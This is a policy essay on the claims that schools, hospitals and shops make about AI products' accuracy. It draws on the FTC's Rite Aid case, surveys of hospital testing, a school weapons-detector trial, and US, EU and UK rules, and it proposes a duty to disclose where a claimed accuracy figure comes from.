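Rite Aid used technology from two vendors. It did not ask the first whether anyone had tested its software for accuracy, although the contract said the vendor made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of the product's face recognition. Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few shops but did not measure the rate of false matches. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". When Rite Aid changed vendors, it again did not seek or receive any test results. The second vendor's alerts warned that the match was only "PROBABLE" and advised discretion.

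The company could have found many of the errors in its own records. In one five-day period, the software reported the same person more than 900 times, in over 130 shops across the country. A photograph that staff in the Bronx added in May 2020 had produced more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees were supposed to record the outcome of every alert, but they left the outcome blank for about two-thirds of them.

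Employees acted on many of the false matches. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. They also called the police about a Black woman and asked her to leave because the software had matched her with a photograph that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in areas where they were not.

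The FTC charged Rite Aid with an unfair practice. This charge requires substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Customers could hardly avoid injury from a system they did not know about. The FTC also accused the company of violating a 2010 order on data security.

Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, it may not use face recognition in its shops or online for five years, and it had to delete the photographs and any algorithms derived from them. Before using any other automated system that relies on biometric data for security, Rite Aid must test it in conditions that closely match real use, then retest it at least once a year. Each test must measure how often the system is wrong, check its results against a separate source, such as an identity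 document, and look for differences by race, sex, age and disability. Rite Aid must also warn customers about the system, investigate their complaints, and make its suppliers provide the information it needs to assess the risks.

There was no fine. An FTC spokesperson blamed the Supreme Court's 2021 *AMG* ruling, according to Retail Dive.

### What the case means for repeated claims

The FTC charged Rite Aid with using the system unfairly, not with making false statements about it. Rite Aid had told customers nothing about the system's accuracy, and its vendors had expressly declined to vouch for it, so Rite Aid had no capability claim to repeat. The case therefore supports a duty to test that applies even to a deployer that never mentions its product. It does not settle when a deployer deceives people by repeating a vendor's figure. The order's ban on misrepresentation covers only the privacy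 and security of personal information. If Rite Aid had later advertised a system as 99% accurate without evidence, the FTC would have had to rely on the general law on deception or bring a new case.

In its case against Rite Aid, the FTC borrowed its standard of evidence from advertising law. It alleged that the company had no "reasonable basis to believe" that any given alert was likely to be accurate. The order forbids Rite Aid to use such a system without "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that its results are likely to be accurate. Advertisers have long needed this kind of evidence before making a health or safety claim, and the order extends the requirement to acting on a computer's output. A deployer that gathered this evidence before deploying a product would already have most of what it needed to describe the product honestly.

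The FTC's case against Rite Aid is not a strong precedent, because no court ruled on whether failing to test is unfair. The FTC also accused the company of failing to "test, assess, measure, document, or inquire about" accuracy, so it is unclear whether a company would have done enough by asking its vendor for a test report and reading it.

### What the sector rules require

American hospitals have a narrower duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies it to "patient care decision support tools", meaning anything a hospital or health insurer uses to support clinical decisions, from a paper flowchart to an AI model. Hospitals and insurers must make reasonable efforts to identify which of these tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce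 the risk of discrimination from using them.

The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) explains what might count as reasonable. A hospital could read published research, ask vendors which inputs their tools use, or audit how a tool performs in real use. The office expects more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small practice. These duties took effect on 1 May 2025.

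They still apply, although a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the rest of the rule remains in force. It is less certain how firmly the government will enforce it. The American College of Radiology pointed to changing priorities, a reorganisation of the health department and the removal of online guidance.

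A hospital can comply with much of this rule without learning how often a tool is right. A sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases in every group of patients would be poor but not obviously discriminatory. The law firm McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* notes that the rule also leaves out tools unrelated to clinical decisions, such as those for scheduling, staffing or automated medical coding.

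Insurers answer to state commissioners, whose national association adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. About half the states had issued it in some form by 2025. Under the bulletin, insurers are expected to keep a written programme for governing their AI, including testing and validation. When they buy a model, they are also expected to investigate the vendor and, where appropriate, to obtain audit rights and a promise to cooperate with regulators. An insurer therefore remains responsible to the commissioner for a model that a vendor built. But commissioners usually have little direct power over the vendor, and since 2024 a task force of the association has been working on how to oversee outside suppliers of data and models.

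Federal agencies follow two memos that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The first, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. If the vendor will not reveal how the system works, the agency must test it from outside, for example by feeding it cases and checking the answers. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, unless they obtained a waiver. The second memo, M-25-22, requires agencies buying AI to secure the right to monitor and evaluate a product throughout the contract. The memos apply to a veterans' hospital but not to a county hospital or a city police force.

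In 2025, the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI. According to HIT Consultant, it added a certification in June 2026 whose standards include monitoring and validating how safely AI performs. Certification is voluntary, but a hospital might seek it to reassure patients. A certificate would show that the hospital has a process for checking its AI, but it would not confirm any particular accuracy figure.

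None of these rules would require a school district to test its cameras. They also deal mainly with how institutions use AI, so a hospital could follow every rule that applies to it and still put a vendor's untested number on its website.

### How many hospitals check

The best-known figures on local testing come from a *Health Affairs* study by Paige Nong and four colleagues (Healthcare Innovation, *Researchers*, 2025). It used a 2023 survey answered by 2,425 American hospitals, about 65% of which used AI or other predictive models. Of those that did, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

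Other accounts have misreported these numbers. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* treats all 2,425 hospitals as users of predictive models. In *AI for Sale*, an article warning hospitals about exaggerated claims, Cerrato and Halamka wrote that 56% had evaluated their models for bias, when 56% was the share that had not. This error was probably accidental, since they work for Mayo Clinic Platform and had no evident reason to flatter hospitals.

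A more confusing difference comes from what counts as checking. The federal health technology office, ONC, analysed the same survey and its 2024 successor, and counted hospitals that had evaluated any of their models separately from those that had evaluated most or all.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Evaluated at least a few models | Evaluated most or all models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2023 | 80% | 63% |
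| Accuracy, 2024 | 82% | 71% |
| Bias, 2023 | 73% | 44% |
| Bias, 2024 | 74% | 57% |

The study's 61% and 44% are close to the stricter 2023 figures, so they probably include only hospitals that checked most or all of their models. A report that "80% of hospitals test their AI for accuracy" and one that says "61%" may therefore describe the same hospitals.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports lower rates from the 2024 survey, partly because it also counts hospitals whose models were not built into their records systems. Of the hospitals counted, 65.6% had evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy and 52.9% for bias, while 53.3% monitored most or all of them after deployment. Nearly a third (32.6%) did none of these things for most of their models.

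These figures probably overstate how many hospitals test their models. Only about half of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and those that test their models may have been more likely to reply. The answers were also self-reported. In ONC's analysis, 15% did not know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy, which leaves only about 3% that said it had not.

The word "evaluated" can also describe very little testing. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that 92% of 25 health system executives interviewed said their organisations evaluate other companies' AI tools before deploying them. Some ran formal test cases, while others relied on a limited pilot. Only 11 of the 25 had a data platform or other environment for testing, and some said that AI embedded in a vendor's larger system was difficult to test.

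Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them, which makes sense because both take the same skills. Rural hospitals and others with little money tend to buy products "off the shelf", as Nong said, and those may have been designed for very different patients. So the hospitals that depend most on a vendor's figure are often the least able to check it. There seems to be no comparable survey of school districts or cities, which rarely have even a small hospital's technical staff.

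### Hempfield's trial

A school can still find out that a product does not work. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried a weapons detector called Wi-AI, made by CurvePoint, which grew out of Carnegie Mellon University. Small sensors near the entrances measure how people and their belongings disturb Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for patterns that suggest a hidden weapon. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the software had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs.

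Wi-AI might have become the school's main security system if it had reached the hoped-for 95% accuracy. "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," said the superintendent, Mark Holtzman. The school switched it off. CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, blamed "environmental challenges" and said that Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment. The company does not currently support operational use anywhere.

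Smith's point is fair, and it also counts in the school's favour. Hempfield kept its existing walk-through detectors while it tried an unfinished product, so no pupil's safety depended on the 95% figure. The district will get its money back because the programme never started full-time, and Holtzman is open to testing the technology again.

The trial was a limited check. TechSpot reported no measured accuracy, and the problems it described were false alarms, which do not show how many weapons the system would have missed. Even with 95% accuracy, the detector could have stopped about one pupil in 20 every morning.

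### A check that a small district could run

A district without engineers can still do a useful check if it asks for the right documents and counts carefully.

The district should first ask the vendor for the full test report, not a summary. The report should give the product's version and settings, the number of tests, the objects and people involved, and who paid for the work. The district should also compare the contract with the brochure. If the brochure promises 99% accuracy but the contract disclaims any responsibility for accuracy, as the contract of Rite Aid's first vendor did, the vendor will not vouch for its own figure. A vendor may have good reasons to withhold the report, such as protecting trade secrets, but the district then has no evidence for the figure and should not repeat it.

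Before starting its own trial, the district should write down what result would make it reject the product. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals specify the expected benefit, the unacceptable failures and the conditions in which staff should not use a system. This is especially useful for a school that has already announced a purchase, because its officials will be tempted to call almost any result a success.

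The next step is to run the product silently. The cameras record alerts, but staff do not act on them automatically and keep the existing safeguards in place. Someone should still look at each image promptly in case it shows a real gun. A hospital can often avoid the risk of missing a real emergency by testing software on old records. UPMC, a large Pittsburgh health system, has a platform called Ahavi that tests outside companies' models on de-identified patient data without affecting anyone's care.

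The district then has to count both false alarms and missed weapons. False alarms are easy to count because every alert leaves a record that someone can compare with what the pupil was carrying. The district needs staged tests to count missed weapons, since they leave no record. With police help and no pupils in the building, a tester could carry an unloaded gun past the cameras at different distances and in different light, both in the hand and partly covered. A hospital can check for missed cases by reviewing the records of some patients the software did not flag.

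Suppose the cameras spot the gun in 38 of 40 staged tests. That is 95%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. The district should therefore not announce "95% detection". It could write, "In 40 tests at our own doors in August, the cameras missed the gun twice." Parents can understand this without any statistics, and it is true whatever the exact rate is. The district could also add that an attacker might hide a gun better than the tester did.

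Finally, the district should repeat the check after every significant update. A new version may detect more guns or raise more false alarms, and the district can't tell which from the old results. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* advises hospitals to set criteria in advance for accepting an update and to make sure they can return to the previous version. Cameras also get moved, and a school's lighting and entrances change, so the yearly test in the Rite Aid order is a sensible minimum even without an update. If the results get worse, the district has to fix the cameras and correct what it told parents.

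The main objection to checking first is delay. If the product works, a month of silent running delays its full protection by a month, and a frightened community may not want to wait. These are reasons to keep the trial short, or to use the product alongside existing safeguards while testing it, but they don't justify quoting the vendor's figure in the meantime.

### Who should test when the district cannot

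Forty staged tests can expose a bad product, but they cannot confirm a claim of 99%. That takes a much larger test, which a district with two schools should not have to run alone. Repeating that test in thousands of districts would also waste money.

The vendor is the obvious candidate to pay for testing, because it has the product, the engineers and the profits, and can spread the cost over all its customers. But it also chooses which tests to run and which results to advertise. Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy and left out the much worse results for other kinds of text. A vendor's own report is useful when it gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, and weak evidence otherwise.

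A state government could test a product once on behalf of every district. It has more bargaining power than any single district, and if it pays for the equipment, it can refuse to fund products that fail. But state officials may have their own reasons to want the product to succeed. A governor who has promised AI detection at every school entrance has staked their reputation on it, much as a superintendent who fought for the cameras has.

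A shared laboratory is a better arrangement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already runs one for face recognition, where companies submit their software and the institute publishes the error rates. A similar programme for weapons detection could test every product with the same guns, bags and lighting, so that districts could compare the results. Vendors could pay a fee but would not choose the tests. The tests would need to change regularly, because vendors would otherwise learn to do well on the old ones.

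A district's liability insurer loses money when it has to pay claims, and it could offer lower premiums to schools that use tested products. But it has little reason to check whether the district's statements are true, because parents who were misled by a false figure but not injured will seldom make a claim. It has even less reason if the law protects the district from negligence suits over those statements.

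Even the best laboratory result would not replace a local check. Rite Aid's software might have done well on sharp photographs in a laboratory and still failed on blurry ones from a shop camera at night. The most practical arrangement is for a laboratory to measure how many weapons a product can detect, at the vendor's expense, while each district counts its own false alarms and runs a few staged tests at its doors. A district that can't count false alarms or run staged tests may still decide to install the cameras, but it should not give parents a figure for how accurate they are.

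### Contracts that restrict testing or publication

A district that is able to test a product may not be allowed to. Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results without the seller's permission. Programmers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests of database software in the early 1980s displeased Oracle. Vendors can also refuse to let outsiders test at all, as Flock has done with the research company IPVM.

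Vendors have some legitimate reasons for such limits. A badly designed test can damage a good product's reputation, and publishing the exact conditions in which a scanner misses a gun could help an attacker. But a vendor can protect itself against a bad test by seeing the results before publication and publishing a reply. A school can publish its overall detection and false alarm rates while keeping the sensitivity setting and the scanner's weak spots confidential.

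Congress has already limited these clauses for one kind of product. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, companies that want federal certification for their health records software generally may not stop customers from discussing its usability, its security or their experience of using it. No similar federal rule protects schools that buy weapons detectors. Public-records laws may force a district to release its results anyway, but vendors can argue that trade-secret or security exemptions apply.

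Before signing a contract, a district should ask for the right to run its own tests and publish the main results. It should also ask for notice of updates and for a refund if the product falls short of a performance figure written into the contract. A small district may not get all of these terms on its own, but several districts buying together might. If a vendor advertises 99% but rejects a refund clause set at 90%, the district has reason to doubt the advertised figure.

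## What deployers could be required to disclose

A school district that doubts a vendor's figure doesn't have to tell parents. Many recent laws require deployers to tell people that they use AI, but few require them to say how well a product works, and almost none require them to say where that information came from.

### Use, performance and source

Deployers could be required to disclose that they use an AI product, how well it performs, and where their claims about its performance come from. A school discloses use when it writes "We use AI cameras to look for guns", performance when it adds "In 40 tests, the cameras missed the gun twice", and the source when it writes "The 99% figure comes from the manufacturer, whose tests we have not seen". In the invented case, the superintendent's sentence, "Our new camera system detects guns with 99% accuracy", discloses use and makes a claim about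 performance but omits the source of that claim.

Disclosing the use of a system helps because people cannot question one they have never heard of, as Rite Aid's customers found. But a deployer can truthfully disclose that it uses a system and still give a false figure for its performance. Requiring only a performance figure would not help much either, since a school district could comply by copying the number from the vendor's brochure.

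### Europe's AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give accuracy figures to deployers but not to the public, although a parent would want much the same information. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the system's instructions must include: the level of accuracy the provider found in testing, the metric it used, the circumstances that could change the result and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

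According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must tell people when they use a high-risk system from the Act's Annex III to make, or help make, decisions about them. An explanatory recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the notice should include the system's purpose and the type of decisions it makes, but the recital does not mention accuracy.

Public authorities must also register their use of these systems in an EU database, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024). Much of the database will be public, and providers outside law enforcement and migration must upload their instructions for use. A parent could then look up the provider's accuracy figure and compare it with the one the school gave.

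An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Deployers' duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page. Annex I covers AI in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

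Even then, gun-detection cameras will probably fall outside these duties. Annex III includes school software that decides admissions, marks work or monitors exams for cheating, but not software that recognises objects. Most diagnostic software comes under Annex I, so a hospital that uses it will not owe patients the Article 26 notice.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, except that the requirement to mark content made by older systems was delayed until December, according to *AI Transparency*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. It requires that people know when they are talking to an AI system, seeing a deepfake, or being subject to emotion recognition. A patient must be able to tell that she is talking to a chatbot, but Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell her how often the chatbot is wrong.

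None of these articles would stop the superintendent from writing "99%". Article 13 could weaken his excuse, though, because a deployer can hardly claim it had no way of knowing if the vendor's instructions give a lower figure.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required deployers to describe on their websites the high-risk systems they used and how they managed the risk of discrimination. Deployers would also have recorded performance metrics, but in internal assessments. Developers would have had to keep a public inventory, according to *Colorado's AI Landscape*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

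The law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The law firm Davis Polk lists impact assessments and detailed consumer disclosures among the parts that legislators dropped (*Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*).

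Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires deployers to notify people before using automated technology to influence decisions about such things as insurance, housing or public benefits. A prominent posted notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the technology's role and how to find out its name, version and developer. The deployer does not have to disclose how often the technology is right, or pass on the known limitations that the developer must describe to it.

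Many of the institutions that repeat vendors' claims have even lighter duties. Most health care providers need only give patients a general notice that they use "advanced technologies", which they can include with their other notices about patients' rights. Devices that the FDA oversees are exempt from the disclosure rules. Schools can use their existing procedures for student records, and a gun alert probably doesn't count as a decision about access to education.

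The state's draft rules come closer to regulating claims. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) proposed that required notices be accurate and not "unfair, deceptive, false, or misleading". A lender would break that rule by putting a false accuracy rate in its notice, but only general consumer law would apply if it put the same rate in a newsletter.

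### Texas and California

Since January 2026, Texas has required state and local agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. The same law requires health care providers to disclose AI used in a patient's care, and a separate 2025 statute requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell patients and review the results. A hospital could make both disclosures in one sentence on an admission form. Neither law requires the hospital to give an accuracy figure or to provide evidence for one it chooses to give.

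Under California's narrower health care law, a clinic that sends patients clinical information written by generative AI must say so and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. State agencies have a similar duty when they use generative AI to communicate about benefits and services.

California's new privacy rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027, require a fuller notice. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business must describe which personal information affects the output, how the business uses the output, what role a human plays, and what happens if the person opts out. The business does not have to disclose an error rate. The rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, so they do not apply to public schools. Colorado's law has no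 size threshold and applies to nonprofits.

Another California law, from 2023, requires the state's technology department to keep an inventory of high-risk automated systems in state agencies, including any research on how effective they are. CalMatters reported in 2025 that the agencies had declared no such systems. That is hard to believe of a government that size, and it shows how much a rule can miss when institutions decide for themselves whether it covers them.

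### Rules that ask for performance

The most detailed American precedent is a 2024 rule from ONC, the federal health technology office. It required developers of certified health records software to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied. These included the tool's intended use, its known risks, the people represented in its training data, its measured accuracy and fairness, and who had tested it on data other than the developer's own. A hospital could have used that information to check almost any claim about its sepsis software.

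But the information was for clinicians and other users, and the rule gave patients no right to see it. A hospital could read that its software missed a third of cases and advertise a better number without breaking the rule. In December 2025 the office proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider deregulation. If hospitals lose this information too, nobody outside the vendor will be able to judge the claim.

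Britain publishes information of this kind through its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools, with fields for the supplier and the model's performance. Central departments must use it. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the rest of the public sector, including schools and hospitals, to do so.

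Compliance was slow at first. By May 2025, three and a half years after the standard appeared, public bodies had published only 59 records, 53 of them in the previous 12 months (Data in Government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025). *Designing transparency for government AI* reported that the total had reached 125 by April 2026. A later unofficial count, Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic Transparency Corpus*, found 136 records from 73 bodies.

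The government met its target of publishing a record for every relevant tool in its departments by the end of 2025. But the target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025 and excluded their associated public bodies, so meeting it does not show what share of all government tools has a record. A record does not control what a minister tells a newspaper, but it would let a reporter compare the minister's number with the department's.

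More than 20 American cities and counties have ordinances that require public approval before police or other departments acquire surveillance technology. Oakland's is unusually useful for testing claims because a department must report the technology's track record elsewhere, including any effectiveness figures and known adverse information, and then report each year on whether it has worked. Under a similar rule, Charlotte-Mecklenburg's officials would have had to tell the school board about the Glock that Spartanburg's scanners missed. But these ordinances usually bind city departments, and most American school districts are separate from the city government.

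### A duty that begins with the claim

A legislature could require more disclosure without making every deployer publish a technical report. The duty would apply only when a deployer told the public what an AI product can do. A school that announced only that it had bought cameras would not have to disclose anything more. If it also wrote "99% accuracy", or just "detects guns", it would have to provide the information below.

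| Item | What the deployer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Source | Who first made the claim, and any change to the wording or number |
| Tester | Who ran the test and who paid for it |
| Test conditions | The people, objects and places in the test, and the product's version |
| Result | Missed cases and false alarms as counts, with the margin of error |
| Known failures | Problems that the vendor, other customers or the deployer's own staff have reported |
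| Local results | What the deployer found on its own site, or that it has not tested |
| Financial ties | Payments, discounts, shares and publicity deals |
| Date | When the test took place and when the deployer last checked the claim |
| Correction | Where people will hear if the claim proves false or the vendor withdraws it |

The deployer would have to request the information and report what it received, but would not have to obtain evidence the vendor refused to release. It could enter "We asked, and the company would not tell us." "Known failures" would cover any failures already recorded in the institution's files, so an official could not leave out a test with poor results by calling it informal.

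The main facts would have to appear next to the claim, and the rest could go on a linked page. Documents that an institution releases on request would be exempt, because otherwise it would have a reason to release fewer of them.

Disclosure rules need to specify when and how deployers must correct claims. If a vendor withdrew or lowered a figure, it would have to notify its customers promptly, much as Senate Bill 26-189 requires developers to notify deployers of important updates. The deployer would then have 30 days to correct the claim the same way it made it, for example by sending a second letter if the false figure appeared in a letter. Upper Darby, whose page about its scanners stayed online after the FTC sued Evolv, would have had to correct the page or at least add a note about the case.

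### The letter, rewritten

Suppose the vendor in the invented case does hand over its test report, and the district runs the small check described earlier. The superintendent could then write:

> Our schools now have cameras that look for guns. They can miss a gun, and they cannot see one inside a bag or under a coat.
>
> The manufacturer says the cameras detect 99% of guns. In its own tests last year, actors held guns in plain view, and the cameras spotted 495 out of 500. No independent laboratory has repeated those tests.
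>
> We ran 40 tests at our own doors in August, and the cameras missed the gun twice. In the first four weeks of term they also raised 23 alerts. None was a gun.
>
> The company gave us a 10% discount for letting it use our name in its advertising. Nobody who chose the cameras has received money or gifts from it.
>
> We will test the cameras again next August and after any major update. If a figure in this letter turns out to be wrong, we will write to you again. You can read both test reports on our website.
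>
> 30 September

A parent who reads only the first paragraph still learns that the cameras can miss a gun. The superintendent has also replaced "accuracy" with the detection rate the vendor measured.

The numbers of tests and successes take the place of a margin of error, since most parents will see that 40 tests are not many. With 495 successes in 500 tests, the true detection rate under those conditions is probably between 97.7% and 99.7%, a much narrower range than 40 tests can give. The district can put the ranges for both sets of tests in the report on its website. Neither range covers an attacker who keeps the gun hidden until the last moment, which is why the disclosure states the limits first.

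A district with no report and no tests of its own could write a much shorter disclosure: "The manufacturer says the cameras detect 99% of guns. It has not shown us its tests, and we have not run our own." Many superintendents would rather delete the figure than sign those two sentences, and parents would lose no useful information if they did.

### Why require it

The first reason to require disclosure from a school district is that it can ask the vendor for the test report, and a parent cannot. Officials may object that they often know as little as parents do about whether the vendor's figure is accurate, but they know that nobody has checked it, while parents probably assume that somebody has.

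The missing facts must also be important enough to change how a reasonable person reads the claim. They often are, as with the academic abstracts behind Workado's 98.3% figure or the missing comparison in the claim of "less pain" from robotic surgery. But not every item in the table matters every time. The date of a test, for example, is unimportant if the product has not changed. This is a reason to keep most of the detail out of the letter itself.

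This burden is fair because a deployer can avoid it by leaving the number out. That is harder to do when frightened parents demand to know whether the cameras work, but a superintendent then has even more reason to tell them what he does not know.

At present, parents can seldom get the facts this duty covers elsewhere, as Charlotte-Mecklenburg's parents found. If they could, the duty would be unnecessary. If a good public register existed, a deployer could meet most of the duty by linking to it.

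### Cost, unread notices and evasion

Business groups will say that small deployers cannot afford another set of rules. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, made similar complaints about Colorado's rules in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He asked for at least 12 months to comply and criticised the state for not estimating the cost publicly. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that the new Colorado law, unlike the old one, has no exemption for small businesses that deploy AI.

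It is reasonable to ask for a cost estimate, but the duty proposed here should be inexpensive. The vendor can fill in most of the table once for all its customers, and a district that has done no tests only has to say so. Exempting small districts would be a mistake, because they are the least able to check a vendor's figure and their pupils pass the same cameras as pupils in larger districts.

People may also ignore the disclosures. Since February 2025, Australian government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many were hard to find or uninformative. This is good evidence against relying on a separate page that few people have a reason to visit, but weaker evidence against a sentence placed directly after the claim, where anyone who reads the claim is likely to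 see it. Reporters, board members and rival vendors will read the longer disclosure even if most parents do not.

Disclosure might not change what parents believe, since warnings often had little effect on the audience in experiments on conflicts of interest. Counts are more useful than a bare warning, because a parent who reads "missed the gun twice in 40 tests" does not have to guess how far to discount the claimed 99%. Testing versions of the letter on parents would still be worthwhile before writing any wording into law.

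A more serious danger is that lawyers will use attribution as a defence. A hospital could add "manufacturer's figure, not independently verified" to every page and keep advertising numbers it had good reason to doubt. The law should therefore state that disclosure is no defence for a deployer that knew, or had evidence in its files, that the claim was false. Colorado's law has a similar general provision that compliance does not excuse a breach of any other law.

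Some deployers would respond by saying nothing, which is an improvement if it removes unsupported numbers. But officials might replace those numbers with phrases such as "state-of-the-art protection", which reassure parents without making a testable claim. They might also stop mentioning failures that they would once have admitted. A legislature could limit this by requiring every school or hospital that uses an AI safety product to state whether anyone has tested it there, even if the school or hospital makes no claims about the product. This duty would be broader, and harder to justify for low-risk products.

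Vendors and police will object that disclosure helps attackers. British departments may withhold details from their records when publication would endanger safety, harm law enforcement or let people game a system, and *Designing transparency for government AI* describes the government as still working out how to balance openness with security. The rewritten letter gives the number of misses but leaves out the door, the lighting and the type of gun. An exemption should cover details like those. It need not cover the fact that cameras cannot see into a bag, which an attacker can work out for himself. An outside official should approve any exemption, because a district embarrassed by its results would be tempted to call them a security risk.

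### Compelled speech in the United States

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A school district generally cannot invoke the federal Constitution against the state that created it, so a state can tell its districts what to put in their letters. Private hospitals, insurers and vendors could challenge a disclosure requirement in court.

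Their opponents would rely on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the state's power to require the missing information. A government can make advertisers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

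The Court applied that test more strictly in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about state-funded services that included abortion. The Court held, by five votes to four, that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice was not about the centres' own services and abortion was a controversial topic. California had also required unlicensed centres to state that they were unlicensed. The Court found that the state had shown only a hypothetical harm and that the burden was excessive, since even a two-word billboard would have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages.

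The proposed duty resembles the rule in *Zauderer* more closely. It applies only to a hospital that has chosen to advertise a capability, and the required facts concern that hospital's own claim. A hospital that says "We have not tested this figure" is making a factual statement without taking a side in a public controversy. A state could also cite cases such as Evolv and Workado to show that the harm is real.

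Some parts are more vulnerable to legal challenge. A regulator that required a hospital to call its software "unreliable" would be dictating an opinion, so "known failures" should mean recorded events and test results, not judgements about the product. Demanding all nine items on a billboard would also be unwise after *NIFLA*. A short statement of the source and a link would be much less burdensome.

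### Bans, registers, warranties and joint liability

A simpler rule would ban deployers from publishing any performance figure that no independent body had verified. This would spare parents from interpreting disclosures and districts from writing them. But no independent laboratory tests AI weapons detection, so the ban would remove every figure, including a district's honest count of its own 40 tests. In the United States, it would also be harder to defend in court than a disclosure rule, because judges are more suspicious of laws that forbid truthful advertising than of laws that require advertisers to add facts. A ban on quoting unverified vendor figures, with an exception for local counts, would be reasonable for products that people rely on in an emergency.

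A public register of claims would make the disclosure duty cheaper to meet. Each vendor would file a claim once, with its test report, and deployers would link to the entry. If the vendor lowered a claimed figure, the entry would change and every customer would receive a notice. People might mistake a listing for approval, as many probably do with "FDA-cleared", so each entry should state whether anyone had reviewed the evidence. Someone would also have to check that the entries were accurate, which would take staff. Colorado's legislature gave its law department $46,190 for the first year of the state's new AI law, assuming the department would need less than half of one extra employee.

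Vendors could instead guarantee their figures in the contract. If the cameras detected fewer guns than promised, the vendor would have to refund the district, which would probably make it advertise more carefully. But the district might accept the refund and never correct its letter to parents. The guarantee would protect parents only if it also required the vendor to pay for a correction or gave parents a right to enforce it.

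Joint liability would let a person recover all of a loss from either the vendor or the deployer. Suppose a patient pays $10,000 for treatment because of a false claim, and a court finds the vendor 70% at fault and the hospital 30%. If each owes only its own share and the vendor is bankrupt, she recovers $3,000. Under joint liability, the hospital pays the full $10,000 and bears the risk that the vendor cannot repay it. Hospitals would have a strong reason to avoid vendors that could not pay for losses caused by their claims.

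For discrimination claims, Senate Bill 26-189 divides fault between developer and deployer without creating new joint liability. It also generally voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, so a powerful vendor cannot shift its share onto a small customer. The same two rules would suit false statements by public schools, which might have to cut teachers to pay a bankrupt vendor's share. The case for joint liability is stronger for private hospitals and insurers, which can buy insurance and choose their suppliers. But no rule on damages would help the many misled parents who cannot prove a loss.
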